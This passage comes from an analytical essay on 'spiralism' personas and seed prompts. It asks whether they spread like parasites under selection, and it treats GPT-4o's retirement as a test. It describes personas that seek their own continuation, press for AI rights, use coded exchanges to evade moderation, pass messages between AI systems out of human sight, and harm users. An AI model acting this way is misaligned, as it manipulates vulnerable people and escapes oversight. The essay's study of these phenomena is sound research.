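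An experiment could test why users post the prompts. Researchers could show volunteers the same harmless text, randomly telling some that a suffering AI wrote it, others that they were among the first to see a new discovery, and the rest that it came from a short story. Each volunteer could then choose whether to pass it on. If the first group shared it most often, that would support nostalgebraist's account, and if the second did, that would support Lopez's point about self-importance. If all three groups shared it equally often, the beliefs would matter less than either writer supposes, and the explanation would have to come from the text itself.

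## Whether personas or their prompts are scaffolded reproducers under selection

To show that anything evolves, researchers would have to identify what users are copying and show that some versions leave more copies than others because of their own features. Knowing why users post seeds would not establish either point.

Douglas (2026) asked what Lopez's comparison with parasites would predict if it were right. His post, *Persona Parasitology*, appeared in February on LessWrong, where Lopez had also posted. Three parasitologists read a draft and, he reports, found it broadly sensible.

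### Persona, seed or pattern

Douglas argues that the persona is only a symptom of what replicates, though it seems the obvious candidate because it reappears when someone pastes a seed into a new chat. In his view, the replicator is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people and, like a virus, cannot move or act by itself. This parasite works through users, so a user who posts for a persona all day is not the parasite, and he thinks the same is true of the model that plays the character. He adds in a footnote that prions may be a better comparison, because such patterns can also arise without infection.

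If he is right, a persona's intentions are a poor guide to the effects of the pattern behind it. A persona could sincerely want friendship and peaceful coexistence while the pattern spreads aggressively and harms users. The pattern might even spread better if its personas suffer, or seem to, because people respond to suffering.

Nobody has said what counts as one copy of the pattern. A user who believes in the Spiral but never posts might be a carrier. A model that could play the character but never has might also be one, in which case every copy of GPT-4o carried the pattern from the day OpenAI released it. Memeticists had the same difficulty defining units, and the choice of unit changes how many copies are counted. Suppose a woman pastes a seed, restores the resulting persona in 300 new chats and reposts the seed once, but nobody tries it. The persona has 300 new copies, the seed has one,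 and the pattern has no new carriers except her.

A seed and the persona it calls up can be treated as two stages of one life cycle, because the persona may write another seed. Biologists treat an acorn and an oak this way and can count at either stage. Seeds are easier to count here because posts have dates and exact wording. A seed that users repost is a scaffolded reproducer in the same way as a luck letter, since it has a parent text and people do the copying. The persona belongs to the line of descent only as far as its features come from the seed that started it and are passed on to the seeds it writes.

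However, a text can qualify as a reproducer without having had much chance to evolve, for example if three people repost it once each.

### Five measures of a Darwinian population

Godfrey-Smith does not divide populations into those that evolve by natural selection and those that do not. Some are clear cases, others are marginal, and he compares them on several scales. He regards his list as incomplete, but it includes these five:

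- **Fidelity of heredity:** how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- **Abundance of variation:** how much the members differ from one another.
- **Competition:** how far one member's reproduction comes at the expense of others.
- **Smoothness of the fitness landscape:** whether a small change in a member makes only a small change in its success. If altering any single word could make a letter ten times more or less successful, nobody could improve it by small steps except by luck.
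- **Dependence on intrinsic features:** how far differences in reproduction come from the members' own features and not from circumstances. An animal with long legs may escape predators because of its legs, but a lightning strike kills animals of every build.

*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends the claim that competition is central and proposes a further element based on whether members are exchangeable, roughly meaning that one could take another's place. Two luck letters could replace each other, but a seed that works only in ChatGPT could not replace one that works only in Claude, so those seeds may belong to separate populations.

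The table gives rough scores, based on the evidence about each kind of text.

| Measure | Luck letter | Seed text | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | High: photocopies kept the wording, and typists passed on errors | High when users repost the exact words; no data on seeds that personas rewrite | No data on details; the themes recur, but the model may supply them |
| Variation | High: 33 letters had 15 titles | Present, but nobody has measured it | Low in themes, higher in names and symbols |
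| Competition | High over the long run: new types replaced old ones | No data | No data |
| Smoothness | No direct data | No data | No data |
| Dependence on intrinsic features | Plausible for some wordings, but without a controlled test | No data | Probably low: cases rose and fell with one model |

Seeds probably compete only weakly with each other. Luck letters competed for readers, since someone who had just dealt with one tended to throw the next away. Very few ChatGPT users have a spiral persona, even by Lopez's highest estimate, so seeds are unlikely to run out of newcomers, though they may compete for attention within a small forum. Selection can still occur when competition is weak, because one version can gain share while the others hold steady, but poor versions can survive alongside good ones.

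The nearest evidence on smoothness comes from the artificial mind viruses that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred. Those texts spread better after repeated revision, so they could improve in steps. But a language model rewrote whole passages each time, and the receivers were other models. People deciding whether to repost a text may respond quite differently.

The claim that seeds are under selection depends most on whether differences in their success come from their intrinsic features. The 24-word seed that Lopez traced got different responses from different versions of GPT-4o, so its success depended partly on which version received it. Whether anyone copies a seed must also depend on who posts it and where. Nobody has compared seeds under the same conditions, so differences in their success could come entirely from such circumstances.

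### How the route of transmission affects harm

Douglas takes his main idea from a trade-off that parasites face. A parasite that takes more from its host can make more copies of itself, but if it disables the host too soon, it can't pass them on. The best balance depends on how the parasite spreads. An invented example with three personas shows the effect.

| Persona | Weeks until the user stops | Private chats that restore it, at 5 a week | Public posts a week | Public posts in all |
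|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50 | 250 | 1 | 50 |
| Absorbing | 20 | 100 | 6 | 120 |
| Overwhelming | 3 | 15 | 25 | 75 |

The calm persona does best if copies arise only in private chats, while the absorbing one does best if they arise from public posts, even though it exhausts its user in less than half the time. If success depends only on getting one long manifesto into a future model's training data, all three do equally well as long as each user uploads it, and harming the user is no disadvantage.

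Douglas makes the same comparison with biological routes. A long private relationship is like transmission by close contact, which favours parasites that leave their hosts in working order. Posting on Reddit is like transmission by a carrier such as a mosquito, with the user as the carrier, and allows more harm. Putting text where a future model will train on it is like a parasite surviving in soil or water, and allows the most harm. He adds a fourth route, in which AI systems pass messages directly to one another. This route doesn't depend on any human staying well, so nothing would select against harm to people, though he is unsure whether harm would result.

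He concludes that personas that get their users to post a lot should end up much more harmful than those that stay in a private relationship. He also thinks the comparison with disease fails in one way. A very sick host usually spreads less disease, but a person who breaks down publicly over a chatbot may draw attention to it.

This conclusion is still untested because the studies of harm did not record whether users spread seeds. The trade-off is also an assumption. Users may stop because they get bored or because a new model answers differently, in which case harm would have little effect on how long they continue.

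### Douglas's predictions in late 2026

Douglas expected distinct variants to appear within about a year, differing in how they spread and whom they attract as well as in their imagery. In the simplest case, seeds would lead to more seeds and spores to more spores. If everything still looked much the same in late 2026, he would take that as evidence against strong selection. Single personas using several routes at once would count against the parasite comparison.

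In August 2026 the technology site The Verge returned to the subject, and outlets in several languages summarised its article. Two Romanian summaries, Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul* and Adevărul's *Chatboții AI și-au creat propria religie*, describe chatbots from different companies using the same language and promoting the same cause, AI rights. Both also quote a Reddit post that urged readers to spread the message through books, scientific papers, videos, music and social media, which covers nearly every route. Douglas said that this kind of uniform, mixed picture would count against him. However, the Reddit post dates from 2025, and the articles mostly look back at that year. Nobody seems to have sampled personas again in 2026 and compared them with the earlier sample.

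Two newer movements might be separate variants. The Link's *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion piece from January 2026, describes "Robotheism", whose followers give chatbots "sacred prompts" and believe they are "spark bearers", a title the chatbot gives them. According to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, spiral personas often call their users "Flamebearer". The similarity could come from shared descent or from a tendency of the model. Finding out which would take a comparison of the prompts themselves, like the one Bennett and colleagues made with luck letters.

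The other candidate arose on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which opened in January 2026. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the site had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days, and that agents there seemingly founded a religion called Crustafarianism. If the religion descended from spiral personas, it would be an example of Douglas's fourth route. Nobody has shown that it did, and the site's name is enough to explain the lobster imagery.

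Douglas also warns that variants may take longer to separate if few people are involved. In Lopez's chronology, users typically awakened a persona in April and published seeds in June, so one round took about two months. At that rate, only about five rounds would fit between the start of April 2025 and mid-February 2026. A variant that began as one seed in a hundred and yielded 50 per cent more copies per round than the rest would make up about 7 per cent of seeds after five rounds. If users reposted within a week, it would pass half in 12 rounds, or roughly three months. Uniformity in late 2026 would therefore be strong evidence against selection only if the rounds are short, and nobody has measured their length.

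Douglas's second prediction was that the behaviour of personas would settle while their symbols changed. Personas that spread between models should keep the features that help them spread, such as wanting to continue, arguing for AI rights, sharing seeds and forming pairs with users. Spirals and alchemical signs are more arbitrary, so they should drift. The behaviour does recur in the reports, but the spiral does too. The recurring behaviour is not evidence of selection, because a model playing a trapped, conscious AI would probably ask for rights and continuity anyway.

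The symbols are the better test, but the prediction about them is vague. Douglas concedes that spirals may help personas spread because they are associated with growth and recursion. One commenter on his post argued that stable symbols can be an advantage where being recognisable attracts followers. If both change and stability can count as adaptation, neither outcome tests the idea. A more precise prediction would specify in advance which symbols should change, in which forums and how quickly.

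Third, Douglas expected personas to evade countermeasures within months if companies or moderators tried to suppress them. Pereira (2025) says in *Spiralism* that moderators on Reddit and Discord were restricting threads about spiralism by November 2025, though this is thin evidence, and Știrile ProTV reports that newer models are more cautious about the subject but not immune. The best examples of evasion, the coded exchanges that Lopez decoded, predate these measures. Users who founded their own forums after moderators removed their posts were also evading control, but they did so on purpose. Douglas says any evasion would need examining to see whether it came from reasoning or selection.

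He is least sure of his prediction about harm. He expects more very mild cases and a continuing number of severe ones, with fewer in between. The available samples cannot show whether this is happening. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiralling, according to Chandra and colleagues, but that figure covers every kind of delusion, and people with mild cases have little reason to contact a support group. In 2025 Lopez thought that most of her cases were parasitic but not psychotic, which places them between mild and severe. If she rated a new sample by the same standard, she could see whether the share of these cases had fallen.

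### GPT-4o's withdrawals as a natural test

OpenAI came close to running an experiment on these personas when it withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind most of Lopez's cases. The personas should have carried on in other models if seeds kept them going, but new cases should have fallen off quickly if GPT-4o was producing them.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o | What observers reported |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI withdraws it and restores it within days | Lopez sees a clear cooling off during August, with some new cases |
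| December 2025 | Still available in ChatGPT | About half the cases Lopez had tracked are still active |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces its retirement | Some users prepare to move their personas elsewhere |
| 13 February 2026 | It leaves ChatGPT | Many spiralist accounts fall silent |

The first withdrawal is weak evidence by itself. Lopez thinks the withdrawal probably caused the cooling off, and she saw users returning to their earlier interests. But the model was gone for only a few days, and the cooling continued after it came back. Comments written entirely by the model had already peaked in June and July. Many users suspected the restored version was weaker, which would help explain why its return did not revive the activity.

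The slower decline in GPT-4o's use may matter more. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, whereas Lopez quoted an estimate that it handled 65 per cent of queries before August. The two figures measure different things, but use must have fallen enormously. Fortune (2026) calculates that 0.1 per cent could be about 100,000 people. That is ten times the highest estimate of spiral cases, so everyone with such a persona could have been among the remaining users. The overall decline therefore does not show how many affected users had lost the model before February.

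In December, Lopez checked the cases she had originally recorded. If these were the 115 she had mentioned in September, about 57 were still active. She gave the figure in the comments on Douglas's post and added that the number was probably lower by then. Some of that loss would have happened anyway, because people drop hobbies and abandon Reddit accounts. A comparison group of equally busy accounts devoted to some other new enthusiasm would show how much. Her check also measures only how long existing cases last, and showing whether anything is spreading would require counting new ones.

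In the same discussion, the moderator of r/ControlProblem, a Reddit forum about the risks of AI, had the impression that the forum was receiving between a third and a half as many submissions of this kind as when the moderator took over. The moderator offered to collect proper figures if enough people wanted them. The estimate does at least concern new posts, but stricter moderation elsewhere, or users giving up on a forum that kept removing their posts, could also have changed the number.

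Later figures are hard to interpret. Smartmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech summary of The Verge's article, says that many accounts fell silent after February 2026, but that according to Lopez about half are still running. This may be the December figure again. If half of her remaining cases had continued to drop out every three months, about 8 per cent would have been left by August. If half were in fact still running in August, the losses had almost stopped after December, despite the retirement.

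The figure of 10,000 in much of the August coverage is also not an estimate for 2026. Știrile ProTV and Adevărul present it as Lopez's estimate for one point in 2025, and it is the top of the range she gave that year. Loupia (2026) writes in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* that Lopez had counted about 10,000 cases, but Lopez had only made a guess with a wide range.

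Weekly counts of new cases would make a fall in cases easier to interpret. Suppose 500 new cases begin in the last round before a model disappears, and every later persona arises from a seed. If R for seeds is 0.2, the next three rounds bring 100, 20 and 4 new cases. If R is 0.8, they bring 400, 320 and 256, so the personas still die out, but much more slowly. One commenter on Douglas's post wrote, without giving figures, that the end of GPT-4o seemed to have ended new cases at scale, which would suggest a low R.

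Most accounts lack readers, as *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) also notes, and this supports the same conclusion. An account that nobody reads leads to no new personas, at least until a model trains on it. A few popular accounts could make up for many unread ones, so the average number of new personas per account would still need to be measured.

Existing personas lasted partly because their users worked to keep them. Before GPT-4o's retirement in February, PC Gamer described people who were moving their AI partners from it to Anthropic's Claude. One pair connected Claude to a separate voice generator and the messaging app Telegram so the partner could keep the same voice.

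Attachment to GPT-4o also extended beyond spiralism. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. If Lopez's highest estimate is right, at least half of them had no spiral persona. The test was also confounded, because OpenAI left GPT-4o available through its API, which lets programmers use its models, and news coverage of spiralism may have put some users off.

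### Training, selection and deliberate design

A commenter on Douglas's post denied that these entities evolve by natural selection. The commenter argued that everything a model does in a chat is a by-product of its training, and that the company copies the weights without errors, so there is nothing for selection to act on.

This is a good objection to treating the model as the thing that evolves, but it does not apply to the seeds, which people copy and edit after training has finished. Luck letters can likewise evolve even if the photocopiers that reproduce them are identical. But if training supplies nearly all of what makes a persona recognisable, selection among seeds can explain little about it.

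Another commenter gave a more detailed account of how training might do this. Some users find vague spiritual writing extremely engaging. A model that earns higher ratings for pleasing people could easily learn to produce it when a conversation is heading that way and, with more difficulty, to steer susceptible users towards it. The commenter doubted that GPT-4o could have learned to change people's personalities over months, and thought spores and exchanges between personas were incidental, not the cause.

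Lopez's view that most personas appeared without a seed fits this account. Smartmania also reports that even Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, can enter a similar state. The first case Lopez knows of dates from November 2024, so the model cannot have learned this from spiralist posts. In *Spiralism*, Jacobs (2026) quotes the psychiatrist Joe Pierre, who describes the user and chatbot as driving the conversation together. That explanation works for a single chat without assuming any replicator.

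The two accounts differ on what should happen between model updates. If training is the cause, the number and style of personas should change when a company changes its model and stay fairly stable otherwise. If selection is at work, some seeds should become more common relative to others even while the model stays the same. Researchers could measure the contribution of training by giving the same opening messages to a series of models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) provides a set of openers, including a group called "Spiral Tropes", and a scheme for counting replies that reinforce a delusion or push back against it.

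Another objection is that the texts do change in ways that help them spread, but not because of selection. Biological parasites improve only because the worse ones leave fewer offspring. A language model can read a message, work out why it would or would not persuade people, and write a better one without hundreds of failed versions. Lopez says that users and personas do design and test seeds, and one user in the study by Moore and colleagues kept revising a text that restored a chatbot's personality, while the chatbot praised the results as "emergent behavior".

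Douglas replied that selection and careful design are not strict alternatives. People developed effective ways of preparing food and living together without knowing why they worked, because groups kept what worked. He expects something similar here, since one AI reasoning about how to spread a message would explore only a few possibilities and get poor feedback, while many half-random changes, filtered by what people copy, would cover far more. He said he was very unsure of this.

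Both processes may get poor feedback. An author who posts a seed in a forum with ten subscribers learns little about whether it works on strangers, and if none of the subscribers repost it, selection has little to act on.

The Price equation can separate the effect of selection from the effect of changes made during copying. Suppose the share of seeds that ask readers to repost them rises from 20 to 35 per cent in one round. If this happened only because users reposted those seeds more often than others, the increase would belong to the covariance term, which measures selection. If users or personas added the request to seeds that lacked it, the increase would belong to the term for changes between parent and copy. With a record of which seed came from which, researchers might find that 3 of the 15 percentage points came from selection and 12 from rewriting.

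Douglas thinks selection would matter most where people are trying to stop the personas. If companies became good at detecting models with bad intentions, selection would still favour sincere and well-meaning personas that happened to spread. Some texts in the agent experiments grew friendlier as they spread, but this was because the agents reworded them, not because of selection.
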